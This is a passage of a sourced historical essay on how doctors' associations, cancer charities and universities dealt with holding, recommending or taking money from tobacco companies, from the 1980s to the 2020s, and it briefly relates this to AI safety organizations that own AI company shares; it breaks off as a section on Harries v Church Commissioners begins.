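# Tobacco divestment by health organizations and what it implies for AI safety organizations that own AI company shares

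## Endowments, divestment and the shares a charity might refuse to own

Tobacco divestment means selling shares in tobacco companies, or refusing to buy them, for a reason other than financial return. From about 1980, doctors, students and campaigners pressed medical associations, medical charities and universities to divest, arguing that an organization should not profit from a harm it works against. Some boards agreed and others refused. Their disputes are hard to follow unless the reader knows how a charity comes to own shares in a cigarette company.

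### How a charity comes to own tobacco shares

An endowment is a pool of invested assets whose returns help fund an organization's work. Charities, professional associations and universities build endowments from money they do not mean to spend at once, such as a bequest or a gift to pay for a professorship indefinitely. A large university's endowment combines many gifts under one management. Stanford's contains more than 7,000 separate funds, according to Jeff Raikes, the chair of its trustees, in *Letter to the university community from Board of Trustees Chair Jeff Raikes*. Most of the money is given for particular purposes. Harvard, for example, classes 80 percent of its endowment as restricted, according to the law professors Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*.

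Trustees control the endowment and have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and prudently for the purposes of the charity or fund. In the United States, prudence includes diversifying the portfolio and keeping its risk at a level that suits the charity. A board that spread its money over dozens of large companies could therefore end up with tobacco shares without wanting to support smoking. Investors also liked the industry, which had a reputation for low risk and high profit, according to *The investment of public funds in tobacco* (Greenhalgh, 2018). *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco* (Lewin, 1990) cited estimates that institutions, mainly banks, pension funds and insurers, held more than 60 percent of all tobacco stock.

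A mission-conflicting holding is an investment that gains value from the activity or harm its owner exists to reduce, such as a cancer charity's stake in a cigarette maker. Even Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, who oppose divestment by universities altogether, say that if Greenpeace put its endowment directly into a whale-blubber plant, one could plausibly call this a breach of the duty of loyalty, though they know of no court decision on the point. Universities are harder to classify because their legal purpose is research and education, which few businesses work against, but many also run hospitals. C. Everett Koop, a former US Surgeon General, told an audience at the University of Texas that its cancer hospital treated 10,000 people a year because they had smoked, while the university had almost $50 million invested in tobacco. The speech is recorded in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and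 Society's *Ongoing Relationships Between the Tobacco Industry and Universities* (2025), a compilation from an archive at the University of Alabama.

### Who profits and who can sell

How easily an organization can get rid of a share depends on how it owns it. An organization that holds shares directly has them in its own name, keeps any gains and can sell whenever its board decides to. The City University of New York (CUNY) had about $3.5 million of tobacco stock in a $60 million portfolio in May 1990, and its trustees voted 9 to 2 to sell at the first meeting with the subject on the agenda. A board that replaces a few such shares with others of similar risk loses little.

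A pooled fund holds many companies' shares on behalf of many investors. The most common kind, an index fund, buys whatever is on a published list of companies. A charity that invests in a pooled fund profits from any tobacco shares it holds, and can only get rid of them by leaving the fund. Moving to a screened fund can mean higher fees. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff compare two index funds from the same American firm, one covering the total market and one that screens companies on social and environmental grounds. The first holds 3,818 stocks and charges 0.015 percent a year, while the second holds 268 and charges 0.11 percent. On a billion-dollar endowment, the difference is about a million dollars a year.

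This matters more now than it did in the 1980s, because universities have handed most of their investing to outside managers. Harvard directly held only about $1.6 billion of its $53.2 billion endowment in 2024. A university that announces it has sold its "direct" holdings in an industry may have had almost none to sell, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call most such announcements disingenuous.

In a staff pension fund the gains belong to present and future pensioners. The employer may have no power to order a sale, and people can dispute who does. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' body, sponsored a retirement plan for its members which in 1981 included shares in three cigarette makers. The AMA's executive vice president told The Wall Street Journal, in *Doctor's Dilemma* (1981), that a trust agreement with the Bank of New York put the portfolio beyond the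 AMA's control and allowed investment only on economic grounds. Stephen Barrett, a psychiatrist, replied that nothing prevented the AMA from asking the bank to sell. Barrett had a point, since a sponsor can ask even if the trustee may refuse.

An organization can also divest one fund and overlook another. The AMA eventually sold the retirement plan's tobacco shares, but its employees' savings plan still had money in tobacco companies in 1997, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Embarrassing Matter of the AMA’s Investment in Tobacco Stocks*. The College Retirement Equities Fund, which invests the pensions of American university teachers, kept its tobacco shares but opened a separate tobacco-free account so that each teacher could choose.

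Government ministers could also claim a lack of control. In 1985, a member of parliament asked whether Britain's health authorities would have to stop investing in cigarette manufacturers. Kenneth Clarke answered for the government that the authorities held such shares as trustees, and that it was up to the trustees to weigh any non-financial considerations (Hansard, 1985).

### Shares, grants and investment advice

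Health organizations had other ties to the tobacco industry besides owning its shares, and campaigners often complained about several of these ties together. With a research grant, a tobacco company pays a university to do some work, but the university gets no stake in the company. Blum and Daynard (1994), in *A Review of Divestment by Medical Organizations and Academic Institutions*, cite a 1992 AMA survey in which 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied took research money from the industry. The AMA treated shares and grants separately. In 1986 it wrote to every American medical school calling for the sale of tobacco shares, but in 1992 it rejected a statement that the schools should refuse tobacco research money.

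Ruth Malone, a nursing researcher who studied the industry's internal papers with Nathaniel Wander, thinks this is inconsistent, and calls divestment and research funding "two sides of the same coin". They found that Philip Morris had used the offer of research funds, and the threat of losing them, to discourage universities from selling their shares, as UCSF reported in *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004). A grant could therefore become a reason to keep the shares, but a university that sells all its shares may still accept research money from the industry.

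An association that owns no tobacco shares may still advise its members to buy them, and the members take the profit. *Tobacco shares for U.K. doctors?* (The Press, 1984) reported that the British Medical Association's advice company was recommending tobacco shares, and that the association's treasurer defended this by saying that the morality of buying them was a matter for each doctor. The link could be well hidden. In *Tobacco link with insurance*, Siderfin (1998), a general practitioner, described nearly taking out life insurance that the advice company had endorsed, then learning that the tobacco group BAT owned the insurer. An association has to change its recommendations to end such ties, because selling its own shares does not affect them.

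### Three arguments for selling

According to the complicity argument, profiting from a serious harm is wrong in itself, even if selling the shares does nothing to reduce the harm. Harvard gave this as one of its reasons when it sold its tobacco stock in 1990. Its president, Derek Bok, wrote that the university did not wish "to be associated as a shareholder" with companies whose products put other people at substantial and unjustified risk.

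The credibility argument is that people trust, or should trust, an organization less when it speaks against a harm it profits from. Edith Everett, the trustee who proposed that CUNY sell its tobacco shares, told her colleagues that owning part of a company that sets out to addict young people "calls education leadership into question".

According to the effect argument, selling shares weakens the company or turns opinion and law against it. Tobacco Free Portfolios, a group founded in 2015, asks banks, insurers and pension funds to pledge not to finance the tobacco industry. It expects that a shortage of capital will make the industry's operations harder and more expensive in the long run. By August 2024 the pledge had 210 signatories managing more than $18 trillion, according to *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*.

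People often offer these arguments together, but it is possible to accept some and reject others. Bok had for years refused to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. *Ethereal Ethics*, in The Harvard Crimson, quotes a statement in which he called selling them a "costly and ineffective" way of fighting apartheid. In 1988 Harvard's treasurer, Roderick MacDougall, was just as doubtful about tobacco, and asked how anyone could influence the companies by selling their stock (Yoo, 1988, *Harvard Mulls Tobacco Divestment Because of Sales in Third World*). Harvard could consistently sell its tobacco shares anyway, because someone can object to the profit itself without believing that the sale will hurt anybody.

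Someone can also accept the credibility argument alone. A trustee might think that adults are free to smoke and see nothing shameful in a dividend from a lawful business, yet still want a cancer charity to sell its tobacco shares, only because legislators and patients would otherwise discount what it tells them. The credibility and complicity arguments also differ on secret holdings. On the credibility argument, a secret holding doesn't damage public trust in the charity until somebody finds it, whereas on the complicity argument it is equally bad for as long as the charity owns it. A campaigner who cares only about effects might be glad for a charity to keep its shares if they gave it some influence over the company.

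### What an owner can do besides sell

Engagement means keeping shares in order to press a company to change, by voting or by talking to its managers. Harvard preferred engagement, and *Tobacco Divestment Weighed* (Bernstein, 1988) described its policy as deliberately keeping stock to put pressure on companies. Harvard tried this with tobacco before selling its shares, writing in 1988 to the tobacco companies in its portfolio about their marketing in developing countries. Some did not supply the information it asked for. Others had decided against following the World Health Organization's marketing code, or disputed that tobacco causes disease. Harvard sold partly because it believed it could not influence these companies by remaining a shareholder, according to *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* (Harvard University, 2024).

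Shareholders can also put resolutions to a vote. In the spring of 1990, after a ruling by the US securities regulator, tobacco companies had to let their shareholders vote on whether to leave the tobacco business by 2000. The resolutions failed, and their supporters expected to bring them back every year.

An owner may instead refuse only future purchases, which investors call negative screening. This counts as divestment even where the owner has nothing to sell, and Harvard adopted such a rule after its sale. Deciding what counts as a tobacco company is awkward, since a supermarket sells cigarettes and a packaging firm may supply the boxes. *Institutional investment in addictive industries* (Berret, Marionneau and colleagues, 2024) covers 161 investors who had signed the tobacco-free pledge. Of these, 47 percent excluded any company with revenue from tobacco production, and another 18 percent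 set the limit at 5 percent of revenue or higher. For about a third, no figure was public.

Disclosure is the least demanding option for the owner, who publishes the holding and lets members, donors and patients judge it. Sometimes outsiders publish it instead, as Physicians for a Smoke-Free Canada did in January 2011 when it listed the Canadian institutions with tobacco shares and their estimated dividends. The list included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which held about $22 million of Philip Morris International. Disclosure ends the secrecy, but the owner still profits from tobacco. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* explains that the guidelines to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty recommend that governments require officials both to declare and to give up direct interests in the industry.

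### Sin stocks and the evidence on smoking

Religious investors were the first to refuse investments on ethical grounds. *The roots of ethical investing* traces the idea to Islamic teaching and to Jewish law on an owner's responsibility to prevent harm, and in the West mainly to Methodists and Quakers. In 1758, Philadelphia's Quakers forbade members to take part in the slave trade, and in 1760 John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached that people ought not to gain money at the expense of life (Corporate Knights, *A short history of responsible investing*). According to Healey (2012), Wesley was thinking of trades such as tanning, which could ruin a worker's health. Blum and Daynard write that by the mid-19th century some American religious orders were refusing to invest in "sin stocks", meaning alcohol, gambling and tobacco.

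At that date nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Strong evidence came in 1950, when researchers published five studies comparing the smoking habits of patients with and without the disease. In the best-known British study, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) matched 709 lung cancer patients, most of them in London hospitals, with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing the disease. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, calculates by modern methods that their figures imply smokers had fourteen times the risk of non-smokers, a difference too large to be explained by bias. Doctors still resisted the finding, and Thun says this was because most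 of them smoked.

Official opinion took longer. The US Public Health Service accepted in 1957 that the evidence pointed to a causal link. In a 1962 report, the Royal College of Physicians in London asked the government to act against cigarettes and doctors to help their patients stop smoking. The college's later account, *Smoking and health 1962*, describes a hostile reception in some quarters and sales of more than 50,000 copies in the United States. The US Surgeon General's committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles and reported in January 1964 that the average smoker's risk of lung cancer was nine to ten times that of a non-smoker. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the Surgeon General released the committee's report on a Saturday partly to soften its effect on the stock market.

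So investors knew that tobacco share prices were connected to smokers' health. Yet Blum and Daynard date the start of tobacco divestment to 1978, when young doctors in the AMA sent its executive director a confidential memorandum about the retirement plan. That was 14 years after the Surgeon General's report and 25 years after the AMA banned cigarette advertising from its journal. Harvard did not divest until 1990.

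Part of the delay came from people who already believed in ethical investing. In 1986 Alan Blum, a family physician who led much of the early campaign, went to a meeting on ethical investing where investment managers from leading universities and colleges discussed South Africa and nuclear weapons. When Blum asked about cigarettes, they groaned and accused him of wanting to take away people's freedom to smoke. They softened only when he mentioned that Philip Morris had a large stake in a South African cigarette company.

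The same question now arises for AI safety organizations, because some of them, or their funders, own stakes in the companies that build advanced AI. These organizations are nonprofits that work to reduce serious risks from advanced AI through research, evaluation, advocacy or grants. Many of them want to reform those companies rather than abolish them, which gives them a reason to consider engaging with them as shareholders. A cancer charity with tobacco shares could more easily dismiss engagement.

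## Doctors' associations that owned or recommended tobacco shares

In the early 1980s, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the British Medical Association (BMA) opposed smoking while helping some members profit from it. The AMA sponsored a retirement plan that held $1.4 million in tobacco shares. In June 1981 its delegates refused to sell the shares, but by the end of September the plan no longer held any. The BMA jointly ran a company that advised doctors to buy tobacco shares, and in 1984 the BMA's junior members narrowly voted against asking for this advice to stop.

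Alan Blum led the campaign against the AMA's shares and also assembled much of the evidence about it. He curated the University of Alabama archive that holds the cuttings and letters. Two other people who wrote histories of the affair had worked with him, one at a medical journal he edited and the other in his campaign group. Newspapers of the time confirm the main events but complicate his account in a few places.

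### Tobacco money before the dispute over shares

In December 1963, a month before the Surgeon General's committee reported on smoking, the AMA set aside $500,000 for research on tobacco and health. Its research foundation could also accept outside money if the donors attached no restrictions. Within weeks, six tobacco companies offered $10 million over five years, and in 1968 they pledged another $8 million. According to *The AMA tackles smoking* (Rosenberg, 1983), the AMA hoped to find the harmful components of tobacco and remove them so that people could smoke safely.

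The AMA was also opposing warning labels on cigarette packs. Its executive vice president, F. J. L. Blasingame, told federal regulators that the risks were common knowledge. Frank Thompson, a New Jersey congressman, suspected that the AMA was siding with the tobacco industry in exchange for tobacco-state congressmen's votes against Medicare, the public health insurance for older people that the AMA was fighting. Blasingame called the charge "slanderous".

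*AMA rewrites tobacco history* (Blum and Wolinsky, 1995) agrees with Thompson. It cites a 1971 memo that came out in a lawsuit. According to the memo, the AMA found the research program "a great liability" but was anxious not to displease congressmen from tobacco areas. The memo was written six years after Congress passed Medicare, so it is weak evidence about why the AMA took the money in 1964. It is better evidence about why the AMA was slow to stop taking it.

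Blum and Wolinsky also write that the AMA collected $18 million from the industry. Their source, Rosenberg, wrote only that the companies had pledged the last $8 million. In Cohen (1986), *AMA's ambivalence on the tobacco issue*, an Associated Press feature, AMA trustee Ron Davis put the total at $15 million over ten years. By either figure, the research money was more than ten times the value of the shares that later caused trouble.

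The harshest account of the program is Solberg (1997), *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation*, written by a member of Blum's group. Solberg found that at least 247 of the program's 795 grants went to institutions where members of the awarding committee worked. The industry's support ended in 1973, and both sides agreed to make no formal statement about it. The program's final report, in 1978, concluded that smoking played an important role in chronic lung disease and gravely endangered people with heart disease. The president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, attacked the report. Solberg thinks the companies still benefited, because for nearly 14 years they could point to the program as evidence that scientists had not settled whether smoking was harmful.

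### The residents' proposal

The young doctors who wrote the confidential memorandum about the shares were residents, still training in a specialty. Blum and Daynard date it to 1978, but according to *The Unfiltered Truth About Smoking and Health* (2019), an exhibition guide from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, the residents raised the matter in 1979. The Associated Press reported in June 1981 that Blum had introduced the resolution two years earlier, which fits the later date. Both dates could be right if the residents wrote privately in 1978 and made a formal proposal in 1979.

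The leadership dismissed the memorandum on the grounds that the cigarette companies were diversifying into other products and that the AMA could not prevent its investment division from seeking the highest possible return. The companies were diversifying, but they still sold cigarettes. The leadership kept using versions of the second argument until the shares were sold.

Blum was by then running Doctors Ought to Care (DOC), which became known for satirical advertisements mocking cigarette brands. An association of resident doctors at Miami hospitals gave it $2,000 in 1978. Not all residents in the AMA supported him, however. In the spring of 1980, their section's governing council resolved to take back the $1,000 from a public-speaking award he had won. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *A Smoke-Filled Room at the American Medical Association* includes a recording of the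 council debating how to do it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tobacco resolution passed only narrowly when the section voted on it that July. Blum's later histories may reflect his quarrels with some of his fellow residents as well as with the leadership.

### The vote of June 1981

The House of Delegates, which makes the AMA's policy, debated the resolution in Chicago on June 10, 1981. The Michigan Daily ran an Associated Press story about the debate the next day, *AMA refuses to sell tobacco stock* (1981). Blum said he was "terribly embarrassed" that his profession had to defend owning cigarette stock. He called the tobacco companies worse than any drug pusher and blamed them for more deaths than heroin, handguns and all other drugs combined. Donald Winston, a Houston doctor, told the delegates that tobacco was the leading preventable cause of death and that supporting it embarrassed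 the AMA.

These speakers mostly made the complicity argument. After the vote, Blum added the credibility argument, saying people would "perceive that the AMA is not now acting in the public interest". Nobody in the report makes the effect argument, that selling $1.4 million of shares would hurt Philip Morris.

John Coury, the vice-chairman of the trustees, repeated the leadership's claim that the AMA had no legal control over the Bank of New York's choices. Edward Streich, an AMA lawyer, explained that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had ruled in 1974 that the AMA would be regulated as an investment company under federal law if it kept the power to make investment decisions. The AMA preferred to give the bank complete control and keep only the right to choose its investment advisers. Streich said the AMA could ask the bank to sell but couldn't require it to.

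This was a reasonable explanation of why the AMA could not order a sale, but a poor reason to vote against the resolution, because the delegates could still have told the AMA to ask the bank to sell, as Stephen Barrett had pointed out in March. If the bank had refused, the AMA could presumably have looked for another manager, since it had kept the power to choose one.

The leadership had a better argument in its duty to the pensioners. Only 3,500 of the AMA's 232,000 members belonged to the plan, so a vote to sell would have let most members make a moral gesture with other doctors' savings. The doctors in the plan had some right to expect its manager to consider only their retirement. But little money was at stake. An AMA spokeswoman put the fund at $139 million, and Cohen's later feature put it at $113 million, so the tobacco shares made up between 1 and 1.2 percent of it, or about $400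 for each doctor in the plan. Even if the tobacco shares had returned five percentage points a year more than their replacements, selling them would have cost each doctor about $20 a year.

The delegates defeated the resolution in a voice vote that the Associated Press described as "decisive but close." The American Cancer Society would not comment. Blum predicted that the AMA would eventually give up its cigarette investments, and it did so less than four months later.

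### Ridicule and the sale

On June 15, the Chicago Tribune printed a Wayne Stayskal cartoon titled "Cigaret Stock in AMA Pension Fund". A newspaper in Worcester, Massachusetts, ran another cartoon beside the news that the AMA was keeping its shares. On September 29, NBC reported that the AMA had sold them. The next day, The Christian Science Monitor's *AMA divests itself of tobacco stock* (1981) reported that the AMA had sold its shares in R. J. Reynolds and Philip Morris "in recent weeks".

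The Alabama archive says the AMA divested "quietly", which is fair if it means that the delegates held no second debate. The sale does seem to have come between their summer and winter meetings. But the AMA was hardly hiding it, since an AMA representative confirmed the sale to the press and a national television network reported it.

Accounts differ slightly on why the AMA changed its mind. The Christian Science Monitor mentions only pressure from members, including residents and medical students, who called the holding hypocritical. Rosenberg credits both the members and bad publicity. Medical World News, a magazine for doctors, blames the newspapers, under the headline "Stung by press criticism, AMA jettisons tobacco stock".

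The timing suggests that publicity decided it. The residents had been calling the holding hypocritical for at least two years, and in June the delegates heard the argument and voted against it. Nobody reported a new argument over the summer, but by September the AMA had gained a public reputation for owning cigarette stock. Still, the newspapers had a story, and Stayskal had a subject to draw, only because the members had forced a vote instead of stopping at a confidential memorandum.

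It is less clear how the AMA got around its agreement with the bank. Most likely someone asked the bank to sell and the bank agreed, as Barrett had said it could. If so, the legal obstacle that the leadership described in June was minor.

Rosenberg complains that none of the editorial writers who scolded the AMA looked into the cigarette advertising in their own newspapers or credited the AMA for urging an end to tobacco subsidies. Blum's group later had a similar complaint about television. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Doctors Ought to Care*, NBC's "Today" show made a five-minute feature about the group's satirical advertisements but never broadcast it. Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds were major NBC advertisers through their food companies. That is suspicious, but NBC gave no reason, and programs often drop features.

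### The AMA after the sale

Selling the shares did not immediately make the AMA's leaders bolder about tobacco. In September 1982 the editor of its journal, George Lundberg, told his staff that AMA executives wanted caution on three politically sensitive subjects: tobacco, nuclear war and abortion. The AMA's delegates were moving faster. That year they endorsed a bill to require self-extinguishing cigarettes, which the board had refused to support in 1980, and opposed giving out free cigarettes as a promotion.

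In June 1985 they decided that the AMA should lead an effort to end smoking by 2000. The sponsor, Ed Calhoon of Oklahoma, said a strong position was necessary because some members and the public thought the AMA had been "a bit negligent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Told It Should Lead Fight to End Smoking by 2000*. The AMA had sold its tobacco shares nearly four years earlier, but the sale had not repaired its reputation.

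The AMA did not remove the cigarette machines from its Chicago headquarters until 1985. That year its president, Harrison Rogers, sold a part interest in Georgia farmland where tobacco grew. He said he had seen the land once and hadn't known about the crop. Critics told Cohen that the AMA had stalled for decades. M. Roy Schwarz, an AMA executive, answered that a scientific and democratic organization needs time to reach a consensus, and that the AMA now probably had the most aggressive anti-smoking policies of any health organization.

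Cohen found that critics and AMA officials agreed that the new energy against tobacco came largely from young doctors who did not smoke. About 60 percent of American physicians smoked in the late 1940s, compared with 15 percent by 1986. Publicity may explain why the AMA sold its tobacco shares when it did, in September 1981, but it would probably have sold them within a few years anyway, as its older smokers retired and people like Blum replaced them.

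Blum and Daynard report that the AMA wrote to medical schools in 1986 urging them to sell their tobacco shares. Blum seldom gave the AMA credit for anything, so there is little reason to doubt this. His own group had started earlier, launching Project SNUFF (Stop Noxious University Funding Forever) in 1984, which persuaded several medical schools to drop their tobacco investments. The various American campaigns combined as the Tobacco Divestment Project around 1990, as the first large universities were selling.

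The American Public Health Association joined the campaign the following year and asked investors to sell. Anne Marie O'Keefe, a board member of the project, said in The Roanoke Times' *Health group urges dumping of tobacco stock* (1991) that the campaign rested on "the moral contradiction of making a profit by killing people". By 1994 the project's leaders were less sure that this argument was the best way to persuade investors. Smokers' lawsuits threatened to bankrupt some tobacco companies, and Blum and Daynard describe a dilemma over whether to warn investors about the financial risk or keep to the moral argument on which they had founded the project.

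In 1996 the AMA went further and published the names of 13 tobacco stocks and nearly 1,500 mutual funds that held them. It urged the funds and individual investors to sell. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Call to Consider* praised the AMA for the reminder but questioned whether it would do anything to stop people smoking. Funds that avoided harmful companies then held only about one-sixth of 1 percent of the money in stock funds, so investors had shown little interest in the idea.

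The following March, Kent (1997) reported in Physician's Weekly that the AMA employees' 401(k) savings plan held tobacco shares. This was less damning than the 1981 holding, because employees in such plans normally choose from a list of mutual funds, and it is hard to find a broad fund that holds no tobacco companies. But the employer usually decides which funds are on the list, and the AMA had apparently not checked its plan's funds for tobacco, even though it had just told the whole country to check theirs.

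The AMA's political donations were a more serious inconsistency. California Healthline's *AMA* describes a study in the American Journal of Public Health, which found that in the 1990 and 1992 congressional elections the AMA's political action committee gave supporters of tobacco exports about $1,700 more, on average, than it gave opponents. In June 1998 the Senate failed to pass a major anti-tobacco bill, and an AMA trustee said the association deeply regretted it. Less than a month later, according to *The AMA's Cigarette PAC*, the committee gave thousands of dollars to help two pro-tobacco senators keep their seats. It then gave the legal maximum of $10,000 to Ben Nighthorse Campbell, who had voted to block the bill.

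The AMA had reasons unrelated to cigarettes for backing these politicians. Blum and Wolinsky say that its leaders would trade away tobacco policy for laws protecting doctors from malpractice suits. Even so, the donations probably helped the tobacco industry more than the $1.4 million of shares had, because senators, unlike small shareholders, can block bills. The donations caused less of a scandal than the shares, perhaps because doctors' pensions invested in cigarette stock are easier to satirize.

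### BMA Services and its investment advice

The BMA's trouble began when BMA Services, which it ran jointly with a firm of investment brokers, recommended tobacco shares. Gabriel Scally, a doctor in community medicine, said in The Press in April 1984 that this was like "condemning the Mafia while taking a cut from the numbers racket" (an illegal lottery). The comparison is slightly unfair, because any money the BMA made came from selling financial advice, and it could have earned that by recommending other shares. But that also meant it had less to lose by leaving tobacco out.

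At a meeting of the BMA's junior members' forum, some members asked the association to stop, but the forum narrowly turned them down. Tony Keable-Elliott, the BMA treasurer who had left it to each doctor to judge the morality of the shares, was also a director of BMA Services. He said the company was only giving the best investment advice available. He also said, "We are living in a capitalist country," and thought that a stand on tobacco would have no natural stopping point, since members could go on to object to alcohol, South African gold and the defense industries.

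Keable-Elliott was right that plenty of doctors would have had other objections. But the BMA could have refused to recommend companies it was campaigning against without settling the ethics of gold mining. In 1984 those clearly included tobacco companies. Alcohol would have been a harder case, since doctors also treat the harm it does. The company could still have given its best advice by keeping tobacco shares on its list and telling doctors which ones they were.

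It is unclear whether BMA Services ever stopped recommending tobacco shares. The AMA could end its dispute by selling a known shareholding and telling reporters, but the BMA had no comparable holding to sell, and a company can change the shares it recommends without outsiders noticing.

Fourteen years later, BMA Services was in trouble over tobacco again when Siderfin complained that it endorsed Allied Dunbar, an insurer owned by BAT. He had learned who owned the insurer from a magazine for doctors. He supported the BMA's campaign against the tobacco companies and was surprised that its own advisers were recommending a company that one of them owned. BMA Services vetted every product it offered, so it is hard to believe that nobody there knew who owned Allied Dunbar.

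By then BAT was already separating its insurers from its cigarette business. Paterson reported in *BAT investors welcome demerger plan* that BAT would merge Allied Dunbar and its other financial companies with the Swiss insurer Zurich, and that BAT's share price rose more than 10 percent on the news. BAT's shareholders were to own 45 percent of the merged business, so many of the same investors would still own both Allied Dunbar and the tobacco company.

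The BMA eventually gave up the advice business too. The insurer Wesleyan Assurance bought BMA Services, and its chief executive talked about doctors as a growing market, according to Informa Insurance News 24's *Wesleyan buys insurance unit of British Medical Association*. In 2014 the BMA decided to end its fossil fuel investments. The AMA's delegates took the same step, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Health Care Without Harm praises American Medical Association divestment decision*. One argument for the BMA's decision, in CleanTechnica's *British Medical Association Ends Fossil Fuel Investments* (2014), was that doctors had "long recognised" that it was wrong to treat smoking-related diseases while investing in tobacco, though the BMA's treasurer had not recognized this in 1984.

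## Cancer research charities and tobacco shares in English law

Britain's cancer charities seem to have given up tobacco shares without a public fight like the AMA's. In July 1996 Gordon McVie, who ran the Cancer Research Campaign, said the charity had "gone to great lengths to purge our investment portfolio of any tobacco shares". The interview is in *Playing with smoke, but not without fire* (2025), a file of press cuttings from the University of Alabama archive. "Purge" suggests that the charity had once owned some, but McVie did not say when it sold them or how much they were worth.

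There is also little evidence about other charities. In 1991 the MP Harriet Harman asked how many health authority trust funds had invested in tobacco companies. The minister replied that the government did not hold this information centrally and had issued no specific guidance (Hansard, 1991). It is unclear whether the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, the other large cancer charity, ever owned tobacco shares. *How to ruin your saintly image* (Smith, 2003) cited a report that more than half of British charities invested in "potentially controversial companies", a category much broader than tobacco. One of Smith's examples, the Leukaemia Research Fund, had embarrassed itself by holding £520,942 of shares in the arms maker BAe.

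The best-documented tobacco holding belonged to a heart charity, the British Heart Foundation. In December 1998, The Independent's *Heart charity invests in tobacco industry* reported that the foundation kept more than £6 million of staff pension savings in a fund that traded shares of BAT and two other cigarette makers. The fund's manager, Scottish Widows, would not say how much of the fund was in tobacco. Sir Keith Peters, the chairman of the foundation's council, was shocked. He had assumed that the charity avoided tobacco, and it did keep its donations out of the industry. The finance director said that a small pension fund could hardly dictate where it invested. But the Cancer Research Campaign and several other charities had asked their pension managers to avoid tobacco, and a financial adviser told the newspaper that plenty of funds did so.

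By the late 2010s most of the largest health charities had written policies against investing in tobacco, which differed mainly in how they treated pooled funds. Civil Society's *Top 30 charities, excluding universities, ranked by investment assets*, published in April 2019, quotes the policies from the charities' accounts. Cancer Research UK, formed in 2002 when the two big cancer charities merged, refused to invest in tobacco companies "directly or indirectly". The Health Foundation owned no tobacco shares directly, and when it found some in a pooled fund, it pressed the manager to set up a new fund. Guy's and St Thomas' Charity allowed tobacco holdings in outside funds up to 0.25 percent of its endowment, and had 0.15 percent, or about £1.25 million. Barts and the London Charity, with £436 million to invest, stated no policy on responsible investment, though that doesn't show that it owned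 tobacco shares.

Wellcome, the richest of these charities, says in *Our approach to responsible investment and stewardship* that it does not invest directly in tobacco, the only industry it excludes outright. Outside managers run about half of its money, so the limit to direct investment could matter a good deal. Marie Curie, which cares for dying people, also forbids only direct investment, but its managers must tell the trustees if they find tobacco companies elsewhere in the portfolio.

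Cancer Research UK's *Annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) describes the tobacco rule as "longstanding" and adds alcohol, gambling, thermal coal and armaments to the exclusions. The charity also puts employees' pension contributions into tobacco-free investments unless they choose otherwise. According to its *Outsmarting cancer Annual report and accounts 2024/25* (2025), the charity has since moved these contributions to a single tobacco-free default fund, so it is unlikely to repeat the British Heart Foundation's mistake.

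### The code against tobacco money in universities

McVie was talking about the Campaign's shares in 1996 because Cambridge University had just accepted £1.6 million from BAT for a professorship of international relations named after BAT's retiring chairman. Cambridge's senior members approved the gift by 1,128 votes to 583. Peters, who also headed the university's clinical school, voted against it, two years before he learned about the pension fund.

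The Campaign was spending about £2 million a year on research at Cambridge. McVie promised to honor the existing grants but said the charity would think hard about future ones. Wellcome, another major funder of research there, had no plans to reconsider.

The Campaign decided to write a code of practice for every university it funded, but took several years to decide how far the ban should reach. When it consulted universities in August 1997, McVie asked whether the ban should apply to a department, a faculty or a whole university. Times Higher Education's *Charity quits tobacco habit* (1997) quotes Clive Turner of the Tobacco Manufacturers' Association, who called the plan "health fascism". He said that researchers could judge for themselves whose money to take, which was true but did not oblige the Campaign to fund them.

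*Charity eschews tobacco cash* (Times Higher Education, 1997) reports that the October draft applied the restriction at the level of the faculty. *Disseminating the Cancer Research Campaign Code of Practice on Tobacco Industry Funding* (King, 2001) describes a narrower code, which denied grants only to research teams that took tobacco money.

The code did not stop Nottingham University from accepting £3.8 million from BAT in December 2000 for a center on corporate responsibility, far from any cancer laboratory. The university said that it had followed the code to the letter. David Thurston, who led a 15-member team designing cancer drugs there, left with most of his colleagues.

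Cancer Research UK responded in 2002 by proposing a new code that would let it refuse grants to any department, faculty or university with tobacco funding, and favor tobacco-free universities when two applications were equally good. The draft would also have required the charity to criticize such funding publicly. Times Higher Education's *Notts* (2002) reported that only Cambridge and Nottingham then took the industry's money. The charity was spending about £1.5 million a year at Nottingham, so within three years a complete withdrawal would have cost the university more than BAT had given it.

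The charity settled for less in a protocol it signed with Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors. Times Higher Education reported that under the protocol, the charity would automatically refuse research teams with direct links to the industry but consider applications from their colleagues elsewhere in the university. It kept the right to criticize. Its current policy, *Tobacco industry funding to universities*, also rules out teams that might share equipment with tobacco-funded researchers, and makes a university's links with the industry a "key criterion" for major new funding.

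The policy is more lenient about shares. It exempts links through pension, managed or index funds, so a university whose index fund holds BAT shares can still get a grant, even though Cancer Research UK refuses such indirect investments itself. Companies that get less than 10 percent of their revenue from tobacco, such as big supermarkets, don't count as tobacco companies. By contrast, the charity's investment policy rules out any company that "grows, trades or sells tobacco", which taken literally would exclude Tesco, one of its corporate partners.

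Universities' own rules are often vaguer. *Conflicted and confused*, a study of leading British universities, found that a typical policy might refuse tobacco "research funding" without making clear whether that included donations or scholarships.

### The Bishop of Oxford's case

In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (decided 1991, reported 1992), the High Court gave English trustees guidance on investments that work against a charity's purpose.

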